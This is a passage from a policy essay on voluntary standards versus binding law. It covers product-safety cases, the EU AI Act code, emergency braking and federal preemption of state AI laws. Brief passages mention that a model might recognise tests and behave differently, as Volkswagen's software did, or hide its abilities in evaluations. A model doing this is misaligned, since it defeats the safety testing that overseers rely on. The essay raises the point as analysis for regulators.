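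The 1981 law required the commission to gather evidence about the guards and gave manufacturers an argument that the Power Tool Institute still uses. It did not directly stop the table saw rule, since the commission had provisionally decided that the guards were inadequate. But because of the delay, the rule was still unfinished when the commission's leadership changed in 2025, and the new acting chairman, Peter Feldman, dropped it along with several others. ConsumerAffairs' *CPSC drops key safety rules on table saws* reports that he called this a return to "sound science and common sense", while consumer advocates expected more amputations.

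If the 2015 rate continued, about 260,000 people went to an emergency department with a saw blade injury between the rule's proposal in 2017 and its withdrawal. The rule would have prevented only some of those injuries, because it would have applied only to new saws.

### The 2008 law on children's products

In 2007 companies recalled millions of toys, many of them because of lead paint. In August 2008 Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, which used voluntary standards in almost the opposite way. It made an existing toy standard from ASTM International, a private standards body, legally binding within 180 days (U.S. Code, *Mandatory toy safety standards*). The Consumer Product Safety Commission didn't have to show that companies were ignoring the standard or that each requirement was worth its cost.

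In 2008, Congress told the commission to examine the voluntary standards for cribs, high chairs and other durable infant products, and to issue binding ones. These had to be "substantially the same" as the voluntary standards, or stricter if that would further reduce injuries. The commission had to finish standards for at least two types of product every six months. The voluntary standard is therefore the minimum the commission can require for these products, whereas under the 1981 rule an adequate voluntary standard prevents it from requiring more.

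In December 2010 the commission used this power to ban cribs with a side that slides down, which had contributed to at least 32 deaths since 2000. Toy recalls fell from 172 in the 2008 fiscal year to 34 in 2011, but this is weak evidence of what the binding toy standard achieved. Recalls are a poor measure of danger, inspectors were looking unusually hard for lead in 2008, and several parts of the law took effect at about the same time.

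The law also required independent laboratories to test children's products, which was hard on small makers. A $1,000 test adds one cent to the cost of each toy if a company makes 100,000 of them, but $10 if a craftsman makes 100. Small toymakers protested, and in August 2011 Congress let companies with no more than $1 million in annual revenue skip some of the independent tests for a product if they make no more than 7,500 of it a year. They still need independent tests for the most serious hazards, such as lead paint, and their toys still have to meet the standard.

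SB 53 instead exempts small AI companies from most of the duties themselves. The 2011 approach is better if small companies can cause serious harm, because it reduces the cost of proving that a product is safe without allowing a less safe product. It would help less if the safety measures cost more than the proof.

### When the committee gets it wrong

Making a voluntary standard binding doesn't help if the standard is bad. In the 2010s several companies sold inclined sleepers, in which babies slept at an angle. An ASTM committee wrote a standard for them in 2015 that allowed angles of up to 30 degrees, and in 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed to make a version of it binding. In April 2019 Fisher-Price recalled 4.7 million of its sleepers after more than 30 babies had died in them.

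The commission then changed course and adopted a 10-degree limit in 2021. The next year, Congress passed a law that banned sleepers above that angle as hazardous products (U.S. Code, *Banning of inclined sleepers for infants*) and also banned padded crib bumpers.

The committee had written a standard for a product that companies were already selling. A strict limit on the sleeper's angle would have been easy to measure, but it would have removed the product from the market. Committees are good at deciding how to make a product safely, but their members have a strong reason not to decide that nobody should make it. A committee writing a frontier AI standard would face the same difficulty if the honest conclusion were that companies should not yet release a certain kind of model.

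A 1990 law on garage doors used a standards committee more successfully. Children had died under automatic doors, and Congress wanted every new opener to have a second safety device. It gave Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a private testing company that also writes standards, until June 1992 to require one in its standard. If UL missed the deadline, the commission had to write its own requirement by the end of October. Either way, the requirement would apply to openers made from January 1993. UL revised its standard, and new openers now commonly use a light beam that detects anyone in the doorway.

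The manufacturers could not escape the requirement by delaying the committee, because the regulator would then have written it for them. Congress also provided that if UL changes the standard, the change becomes binding unless the commission objects within 30 days. That is a very short time to judge a technical change, but the arrangement lets the law keep up with the technology without a new rule each time.

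### Automatic emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system detects that a car is about to hit something and brakes if the driver doesn't. A voluntary standard and a binding one cover almost the same braking technology, so we can compare them directly.

In March 2016, twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the American market pledged to put automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars by September 2022, and on heavier pickups and vans three years later. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, negotiated the pledge together with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organisation. IIHS (2016) reported that NHTSA expected the pledge to make the technology standard three years sooner than regulation could.

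The carmakers kept their promise to fit automatic brakes. General Motors, Maserati and Porsche had fitted them to only 70–73% of their lighter vehicles in the year to August 2022, but a year later all three had fitted them to more than 95%, according to IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023). On 2 December 2026 the institute announced that the companies had also met the target for all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (*Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026).

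Passing was easy, though. A system qualified if it could slow the car by 10 miles per hour (mph) in either of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. It didn't have to prevent the crash or detect pedestrians.

Congress ordered NHTSA in November 2021 to write a binding rule on automatic emergency braking, and the agency finished it in April 2024. The agency explained in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen in crashes above 25 mph, which automakers' voluntary pledge did not cover.

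| | Pledge of 2016 | Federal rule of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test with another vehicle | Slow down by 5–10 mph in tests at up to 25 mph | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | No requirement | Must avoid them in tests, in daylight and darkness |
| When nearly all new cars must comply | 2022–23 | September 2029, or 2031 under a proposed delay |
| Take-up | All 20 carmakers met it | Most current cars probably don't meet it |
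| Estimated benefit | 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries prevented by 2025 | At least 362 deaths and 24,321 injuries prevented a year |

The benefit figures come from different organisations with different methods, so their exact ratio means little. Still, the estimated benefit of one year of the rule is larger than that of the pledge's whole period. But the pledge's benefits have already begun. IIHS assumed that regulation could arrive in 2025 at the earliest. It still hasn't taken effect, so the pledge has probably prevented more injuries than IIHS expected.

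But the pledge may also have delayed the rule. In January 2017 NHTSA rejected a petition from consumer groups for mandatory emergency braking, partly because the pledge and the agency's safety ratings were already encouraging carmakers to fit it. NHTSA proposed a rule only after Congress required one. This looks like the crowding-out that the LessWrong post warned about, although the administration that took office that month disliked new regulation and might have refused anyway.

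The pledge worked much better than the White House AI commitments of 2023. Each carmaker had promised something that an engineer could check on a test track, and publicly reported its percentage every year. The product-testing magazine Consumer Reports helped to monitor progress. Buyers also wanted the feature, and better brakes could improve a car's safety rating.

NHTSA doubted that ratings would work as well for pedestrian braking, because it protects people other than the car's buyer. It also noted that only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control or rear-view cameras when those features counted towards ratings but weren't required. Frontier AI safety is more like pedestrian braking, because customers may pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes for them but have little reason to pay more for one that won't help a stranger build a weapon.

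### The fight over the braking rule

Carmakers supported automatic emergency braking but objected to the requirement that a car avoid all contact in the tests. Their trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, sued in January 2025. It argued in *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) that the rule was practically impossible to meet with available technology, and that only one of the cars NHTSA tested had met the stopping requirements. The association preferred the European standard, which also gives credit for making a crash less severe. It warned that cars tuned to avoid every collision would brake unexpectedly.

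The court paused the case in February 2025 at the new administration's request, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, with an extra year for small manufacturers. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that the technology has improved less than expected, and that 2025 model-year cars struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speeds and in poor light. The agency is also asking for evidence on whether the rule is practical at all, so it could weaken the tests later.

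Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) opposes the extension. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) quotes the group calling it "an unnecessary delay" and pointing out that the same department is trying to speed up the arrival of driverless cars, which also rely on automatic braking.

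If NHTSA's original estimate is right, delaying the standard by two years could lead to about 724 extra deaths and 49,000 extra injuries over the many years that people will drive the cars built during the delay. These figures are probably too high, because some carmakers will meet the standard early and IIHS finds that many current systems already perform far better than the pledge required. The carmakers may be right that some cars could not have complied by 2029, but poor results from 2025 models are weak evidence of that. NHTSA gave companies more than five years because most cars couldn't yet pass.

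The deadline is easier to move because NHTSA set it, not Congress. A bill, the U.S. House's *Magnus White and Safe Streets for Everyone Act of 2026* (2026), would write the 2029 date into the statute. For now, carmakers must comply in 2029, but a company that expects the delay to go through has less reason to hurry.

The result so far is a weak standard that almost every new car meets and a strict one that doesn't yet apply. A regulator could get more from this combination by planning it from the start. When it accepts an easy pledge for the first few years, it could also set a date for a stricter, binding test. That would make the pledge harder to use as an argument against having any rule.

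### The EU's code of practice for AI

The European Union uses a similar arrangement for general-purpose AI models, in which a code of practice spells out the AI Act's duties in more detail. Independent experts led the drafting, and around a thousand people and organisations took part, including model developers. The European Commission published the code in July 2025, more than two months late and weeks before the duties began to apply.

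Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the 26 companies on the first list of signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Signing the code gives a company an accepted way to show that it has met its legal duties, which apply whether or not it signs. The Commission checks mainly whether a signatory follows the code, and it can take the company's commitments into account when setting a fine. A company that doesn't sign has to explain its own methods and can expect more questions. Refusing a voluntary code matters much less when the law still binds the company. Meta, which refused to sign, still had to comply with the Act, whereas Microsoft and Amazon have no duties under the White House accord that they declined to sign.

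The drafters still had to trade usefulness against feasibility. The safety chapter requires companies to assess four main risks: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Companies must also decide in advance how much risk would be unacceptable, but each proposes its own limit. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, but excuses a company that searches for qualified ones and can't find them. That exception may be reasonable while there are so few evaluators, though it gives companies little reason to help create more.

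The Commission has some power to correct this. If the experts had failed to finish a code by August 2025, or the EU's AI Office had judged it inadequate, the Commission could have written common rules itself. The garage-door law was similar, except that Congress required the American regulator to step in rather than just allowing it to. The Commission can also decide that a company has not met the Act's duties even if it followed its own framework. How strict the code is in practice will depend on whether the Commission is willing to challenge the risk limits companies choose.

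### Standards that weren't ready

The EU had more trouble with high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The AI Act requires that people can "effectively" oversee these systems and that the systems' training data has "appropriate" statistical properties. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn these requirements into technical standards. A company that follows an official EU standard gets a presumption of conformity, which means regulators assume it has complied unless they can show otherwise.

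Pouget and Zuhdi (2024), in *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, warned early on that this would be difficult. The EU's research centre had examined eight promising AI standards and rated them all middling or poor for maturity and detail. Standards committee members were also reluctant to decide how much discrimination or loss of privacy was acceptable, because they thought they lacked the expertise and authority, so political questions like these may go unanswered if a statute leaves them to engineers. Consumer groups agreed that elected institutions should make those decisions.

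The standards bodies missed their deadline of April 2025. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, so companies might have had to meet vague requirements with no agreed way to do so. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties until some months after the standards or other guidance became available. They would start no later than December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and no later than August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

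There is a fair argument for waiting until the standards are ready, because large AI companies can afford more lawyers to interpret a vague law. Pouget and Zuhdi point out that unclear privacy rules had imposed disproportionate costs on smaller European companies. But if the duties start only when the standards are ready, committee members who dislike the law benefit from slow work, although the final dates limit this problem. Lawmakers could create a better incentive by applying a simple, strict rule from the original date and letting companies switch to the committee's standard once it exists. Companies would then want the committee to finish, as waste companies wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to finish its rules after 1984.

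### Whether AI safety is measurable enough

A law that relies on standards keeps most of its force when the standards set a result that an outsider can check. The limits of 3.5 millimetres, 62 miles per hour and 10 degrees can all be checked this way. Pouget and Zuhdi describe a more detailed example, the EU's specifications for tests that diagnose diseases such as HIV. These specify how many experiments a manufacturer must run, who must administer the test, what to record and what score counts as a pass.

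Nobody can yet write a similar specification for a safe frontier model. Engineers can check ordinary software part by part, but nobody designs the internal workings of a machine-learning system by hand, so developers mostly have to test its behaviour. Good test results may not carry over to new situations. Pouget and Zuhdi mention that driverless cars still had unacceptable accidents after more than a million miles of evaluation. An international standard for safety-critical software recommends against using AI in such systems because AI is too hard to verify.

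Safety tests are less reliable when a model can detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and reduced pollution while the test lasted. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions during ordinary driving, and the scandal cost the company more than €30 billion. A precise test is therefore not enough if the product behaves differently outside the laboratory. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the cheating software deliberately, but a model might learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

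Because results are hard to measure, many AI standards cover a company's process, requiring it to assess risks, keep records and name someone responsible. A company can do all of this conscientiously and still release a dangerous model. Process standards make it easier to find out later what the company knew and can prevent carelessness, but giving them the same legal weight as a crash test would be a mistake. A presumption of conformity is particularly risky, since it could protect a company that completed the paperwork and ignored the risks it found.

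Some parts of AI safety are much easier to specify. An auditor can check who has access to a model's weights, whether a company can quickly shut down its agents, and whether it reported an incident within 72 hours. A standard could also set out what companies must publish. Gupta (2024) notes in *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* that developers choose what to include in model cards, the documents that describe a model. Meta disclosed the training data for its first Llama model but not its second. A legally required common format would make these disclosures consistent without anyone having to solve the harder problem of measuring danger.

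Evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities can measure, for example, whether a model completes a set of hacking tasks, and a high score is good evidence that the model is dangerous. A low score is weaker evidence of safety, because the model might have hidden its abilities or the evaluators might have used it badly. A law could therefore sensibly require extra safeguards after a high score without treating a low score as proof that a company needs none.

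Standards also work best for spreading good practices from leading companies to the rest of an industry. This could help a great deal with security and record-keeping, where some developers are well behind others. Standards are less useful at the frontier, where leading companies may create a new risk before anyone has established a good practice for handling it. Even a fast committee would struggle to keep up. UL's 1992 deadline, for example, gave it about a year and a half to add one safety device to its garage door standard.

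For those newer risks, legislators could leave the burden of proof with the developer until a reliable test exists. The 1938 drug law did roughly this, without Congress specifying every test. An AI regulator would need capable staff to judge developers' evidence, and would sometimes decide wrongly. But developers would gain from inventing better tests, because a good test would make approval quicker and more predictable.

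## What a law costs in other opportunities

Persuading Congress to make developers prove that their models are safe would take years, and the people doing the persuading could have worked on something else. Their time is part of K, the opportunity cost in the formula for comparing laws with voluntary standards. A law can also close off opportunities after it passes. A weak law may make voters and politicians feel they have dealt with the problem, and a federal law may stop states from passing stricter ones.

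### What else the same effort could achieve

Suppose an advocacy group can afford one campaign this year. A federal campaign would raise the chance of passing a bill worth 40 points from 10% to 12%, a gain of 0.8 points on average. A state campaign would raise the chance of passing a bill worth 10 points from 30% to 45%, a gain of 1.5 points on average. The state campaign is the better choice, even though the federal law would do four times as much good. K for the federal campaign is the 1.5 points the group would give up by not running the state campaign, almost twice what the federal campaign would gain.

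An incident could reverse this. If it opened a policy window in which the group could raise the federal bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points, the federal campaign would gain 4 points. A group that can move its staff quickly between campaigns therefore gets more from the same budget.

Campaigns for a law also take less away from other projects if people can reuse the work. The FRONTIER Act, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's bill on frontier models, will expire with the current Congress unless it passes first. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on it after 23 July 2026, when the House referred it to two committees. In June, Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) predicted that if Democrats won the House, they would probably work from their own party's framework instead of Trahan's bipartisan deal. Democrats won, so some of the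 negotiating may go to waste, but anyone can still copy the bill's text.

Supporters of regulation can also use up effort fighting each other. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which campaigns for AI safeguards, ran advertisements in Trahan's home state urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Both ARI and Trahan wanted binding rules for frontier developers. ARI presumably thought defending state laws was the best use of its money, but that money did not go toward stricter federal rules.

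### Whether weak measures reduce support for strong ones

Companies may volunteer for a modest standard partly to make a strict law seem unnecessary. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this strategy in experiments on voters, environmental activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes to limit pollution made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined.

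The result for activists and officials is the most worrying, because they follow the subject closely and might be expected to recognize a weak promise. If the result also holds for AI, the White House accord of September 2026 could reduce pressure for a law, though probably by less than an accord signed by the whole industry would.

David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein ran a similar test on government policies in *Nudging Out Support for a Carbon Tax* (2019). Participants imagined being policymakers and considered a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. Some could also choose a "nudge", a policy that steers people without restricting them. The nudge would require large electricity suppliers to enrol customers in green energy plans that they could opt out of. These participants could choose both policies.

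The table shows the share of participants who would introduce the tax. In the rows marked "nudge first", one group decided on the tax before hearing about the nudge, and the other decided on the nudge before the tax.

| Experiment | Participants | Support for the tax without the nudge | Support with the nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, online | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat of the first test | 401 | 72% | 63% |
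| Same, with the tax's costs emphasised | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Second sample, costs emphasised | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Same, but with a nudge about pensions | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Nudge first, online | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Nudge first, graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |
| Nudge first, another online sample | 379 | 70% | 60% |

The pension row shows that a nudge on an unrelated problem had no effect on support for the tax, so a dislike of introducing two policies at once can't explain the results. The researchers found the same pattern outside climate policy. Support for expanding social security fell from 59% to 41% when participants first decided on a nudge that enrolled workers in pension plans.

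Some of the smaller drops, including those in the second and third rows, could be due to chance. Combining all the environmental experiments gives a standardised difference of 0.30, which researchers usually consider fairly small. But a drop of 10 or 15 points can easily leave a proposal without a majority. More than half of the policy graduates also said they had held jobs that influenced public policy.

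The last experiment also tested a remedy, which was to tell participants that the nudge would do little to reduce total emissions. Support for the tax rose from 60% to 72%, and the nudge remained about as popular. Legislators who pass a weak AI law could similarly be honest about how little it does. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, called it "only the first step" in a statement included in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

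The nudge was more like a weak law than its name suggests, since the government would have imposed it on electricity suppliers. Even so, these experiments are limited evidence about weak AI laws. The choices were hypothetical, and participants considered the two policies within minutes of each other. A real legislature would usually return to the subject years later, when it could see whether the first law had worked. A visible failure might increase support for a stricter law, but neither set of experiments tested that.

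Other researchers have found the opposite effect. In two studies of practices such as selling cage-free eggs, company announcements of a change could increase public support for a law requiring it, although the effect depended on people's politics. This may be because the announcements made people notice the problem. Voluntary action can also show that a rule is practical, as Karnofsky hoped company safety policies would.

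The "nudge first" online experiment gives a rough idea of how much crowding-out could matter. Support for the tax fell by about 30%, from 61% to 43%. In the earlier worked example, a strict law had a 20% chance of passing and was worth 40 points if it passed. If a weak voluntary standard reduced that chance by the same 30%, to 14%, the loss would be 2.4 points, and the standard's score would fall from 9 to 6.6, still above the strict law's 5. That probably overstates the loss from a change in public opinion alone, because the chance of passing a law also depends on things opinion hardly affects, such as who chairs a committee.

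### The fight over state AI laws

Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject, which lawyers call preemption. States can still demand more than a federal law requires if that law sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling.

In 2025, Congress considered restricting state AI laws with almost no federal rules to replace them. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large budget bill, and senators then tied a version of the ban to federal broadband funding. Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, reported that the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agreed to cut the ban to five years and exempt laws on children's online safety and people's likenesses. Blackburn backed out less than a day later. She said Congress "has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology", whereas the states had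 passed laws.

The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. That result exaggerates how many senators opposed overriding state laws, because even Cruz, who had proposed the ban, voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. Still, the opposition was broad and included Republican governors. A bipartisan group of state legislators said the proposal had "further united" them.

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband money. The president can't repeal state laws by executive order, so the order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them.

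Obernolte and Trahan released their own draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June 2026. It would impose duties on developers and bar states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, though states could still regulate how people use them. According to Roll Call, a document from Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal standards. The draft would also override a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, which shows that a safety bill can block state rules that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

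*The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, was stricter than California's SB 53 in some ways. Companies that broke its safety rules could owe up to $1 million per day, rather than per violation. Its table of contents also lists audits by independent verification organisations, which California legislators had cut from SB 53.

The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) described the draft as the best chance yet of significant federal action, but noted opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Brad Carson, ARI's president, objected that it would make the current minimum standard the federal maximum. Axios reported that on 16 June, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove the override.

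The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the part of the draft that became the FRONTIER Act. They narrowed the override and clarified the rules on audits and incident reports, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called it the most promising proposal to date, partly because it leaves technical details to licensed verifiers, who can update them as models change. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI acknowledged the improvements but objected that the bill still overrode state safeguards and gave whistleblowers no way to report violations.

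On 16 September, while senators were negotiating a separate bill, 20 organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and a federal floor that states could exceed. "Congress should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards", they wrote in the letter, which ARI (2026) published. Public Knowledge was among them, so a group can accept a narrow override of state laws as part of a deal and still prefer a floor.

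In November, Trahan revised her plan so that the federal rules would be a minimum and states could go further. Her party won that month's elections, so she probably had to concede less to House Republicans. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argued that voters had backed AI guardrails and that Democrats couldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though she thinks the elections could also bring a federal standard.

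### The case for one national rule

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors argue that a single standard would protect the public without making companies comply with as many as fifty sets of rules. Reporting the same incident to several states, on different forms and by different deadlines, costs a company money without making anybody safer. This duplication is hardest on small companies, as toy testing was.

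There is also a democratic argument for federal rather than state rules. Developers usually release the same model across the country, so if California requires a safeguard, people in Texas get it too, along with any delay or extra cost, but they can't vote out California's legislators. Frontier AI is also partly a matter of national security, and federal agencies, unlike states, can use classified knowledge of weapons to test models.

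These are good reasons to have a federal law, but most of them don't require a ceiling. Federal agencies could test models for weapons risks under a floor too. State laws have also differed less than companies feared, because New York copied much of California's. Governments could reduce duplicate paperwork by accepting the same report. SB 53 already allows California to accept a federal incident report in place of its own if the federal rules are equivalent or stricter.

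The democratic argument supports a ceiling, because a floor would still let one large state set stricter rules that affect everyone. If Congress debates a question and chooses a moderate rule, states have less reason to overrule it. But the argument is much weaker if Congress blocks state laws because it can't agree on a rule of its own, as it nearly did in 2025.

A ceiling also needs a clear boundary. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that the wording of the 2025 compromise could lead to many lawsuits and a different kind of patchwork, in which courts decided case by case which state laws remained in force. The June 2026 draft's distinction between developing a model and using it could cause similar disputes. If a state requires tests before a company offers a model to the public, the company might say that the state is regulating development, while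 the state says it is regulating deployment. States might decide not to pass even legal laws, to avoid years in court.

### When a ceiling does more harm than good

Suppose some states have strict rules worth 40 points that cover 60% of the industry, providing 24 points of protection (0.6 × 40). Congress then passes a rule worth 20 points that covers every company. For simplicity, assume all companies comply.

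If the federal rule is a ceiling, every company follows the weaker rule and total protection falls to 20. If it is a floor, 60% of the industry keeps the strict rules and the other 40% follows the federal one:

(0.6 × 40) + (0.4 × 20) = 32

The same federal text therefore loses 4 points or gains 8, depending on whether states can set stricter rules. The table shows what happens as the federal rule gets stricter.

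| Federal rule worth | Total as a ceiling | Total as a floor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 28 |
| 20 | 20 | 32 |
| 24 | 24 | 33.6 |
| 30 | 30 | 36 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 |

For a ceiling to break even, the federal rule must be worth 24, or 60% as much as the state rules. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, proposed a similar test in response to the June draft, saying a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

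A floor always scores higher than a ceiling in this table, but it may be harder to pass. For a federal rule worth 30, the ceiling gains 6 points compared with having no federal law, and the floor gains 12. Supporters should prefer the floor if it is at least half as likely to pass as the ceiling. For a federal rule worth 20, they should not settle for the ceiling even if it is certain to pass, because it is worse than having no federal law.

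The break-even point depends on how many companies the state rules reach in practice. If developers follow California's rules for every model they sell nationwide, coverage might be 90%. The state rules would then provide 36 points, so a ceiling worth 30 would do harm.

These numbers don't settle whether the FRONTIER Act would be an improvement. Existing state laws are fairly weak, so the comparison could easily favour the federal bill. If state rules are worth 20 and cover 60% of the industry, they provide 12 points, and a federal ceiling worth 30 would more than double that. But the ceiling would prevent stricter rules that states might have passed later. If states would have doubled their rules to 40 during the override, a federal floor of 30 would by then provide 36 points, compared with the ceiling's 30.

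Three years is short for a statute but could be a long time in AI. If the trend that METR reported in November 2026 continued, the length of tasks that models can complete would double ten times in three years, a thousandfold increase. During that time, states would be unable to respond to new dangers in how companies develop models. The expiry date is still valuable because Congress usually doesn't act, and if it didn't, states would get their power back.

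### Weak laws that led to strict ones, and one that didn't

People often reply that Congress can pass a weak law now and strengthen it later. American air pollution law is an example. In the 1960s Congress passed several fairly weak laws that mostly paid for research and left the states to act. In 1967 it barred states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, but let California seek permission to keep stricter ones. By 1970 no state had a complete programme for controlling air pollution.

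In 1970, millions of people took part in the first Earth Day, and President Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, a likely rival for the presidency, competed to offer the stronger bill. The Clean Air Act of 1970 set national limits on pollution and required carmakers to cut some emissions by 90% within about five years. The Senate passed its version 73–0. Carmakers eventually made those cuts, several years late.

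The weak laws helped in some ways. They had funded scientific research and trained officials, and their failure was easy to see. California's exemption also let the state keep testing stricter rules on real cars. But the change in public opinion probably did more, and Congress might have passed a strict law in 1970 even without the weak ones.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 did not get stricter for forty years. It let about 62,000 chemicals stay on the market without a safety review. To restrict one, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to show that it posed an unreasonable risk and choose the least burdensome way of addressing that risk. The EPA spent ten years preparing a ban on most uses of asbestos, which causes cancer, and issued it in 1989. A federal court threw out most of the ban two years later, largely because the agency hadn't properly considered less burdensome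 options. The EPA did not ban another existing chemical under that part of the law for the next 25 years.

Congress removed the least-burdensome test in June 2016 and made the EPA review existing chemicals on a schedule. The House approved the final bill by 403 votes to 12. Support was broad partly because the 1976 law had left states fairly free to act where the EPA hadn't. Several states had restricted chemicals, and manufacturers came to want a stronger national system instead of many different state rules. The new law partly met that demand by generally stopping states from adding restrictions on a high-priority chemical while the EPA is reviewing it.

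It is hard to prove that the 1976 law caused the delay. Without it, Congress might have passed a better law in the 1980s or no law at all. But the law clearly made action harder by putting the burden of proof on the regulator, and it let opponents say that the government already controlled dangerous chemicals. Two cases can't show how often weak laws lead to strict ones, but they suggest what to look for in a bill. A weak AI law could help a later reformer if it gathers information and trains officials, but it could hold reform back for decades if it makes a regulator prove every danger in court.

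Suppose, as in the earlier example, that strict state rules provide 24 points and Congress has a 20% chance of later passing a strict federal law that provides 40. Waiting for that law is worth 27.2 points on average. A weak floor provides 32 immediately, so it beats waiting even if it rules out a stricter law. A weak ceiling provides only 20, so to match waiting it would have to raise the chance of the strict law from 20% to 36%. Someone who supports a weak ceiling as a stepping stone therefore needs a reason to think it would nearly double the chance of the strict law.

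The chemicals case suggests the opposite. Companies have more reason to accept a strict federal law when they expect strict state laws without one, just as they have more reason to adopt a voluntary standard when they fear a law. Since many AI companies want a national rule, supporters of regulation can ask for strong federal duties in return for limits on state laws. If Congress limits state laws in exchange for weak duties, supporters will have much less to offer next time.

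Congress could reduce this risk by making the limit on states conditional. State laws could stay in force until the federal regulator had finished its rules and started enforcing them, so companies wouldn't go years without either set of rules. The limit could also lapse if the regulator missed a deadline for updating its rules, which would give companies the same kind of incentive as the 1984 hazardous waste law.
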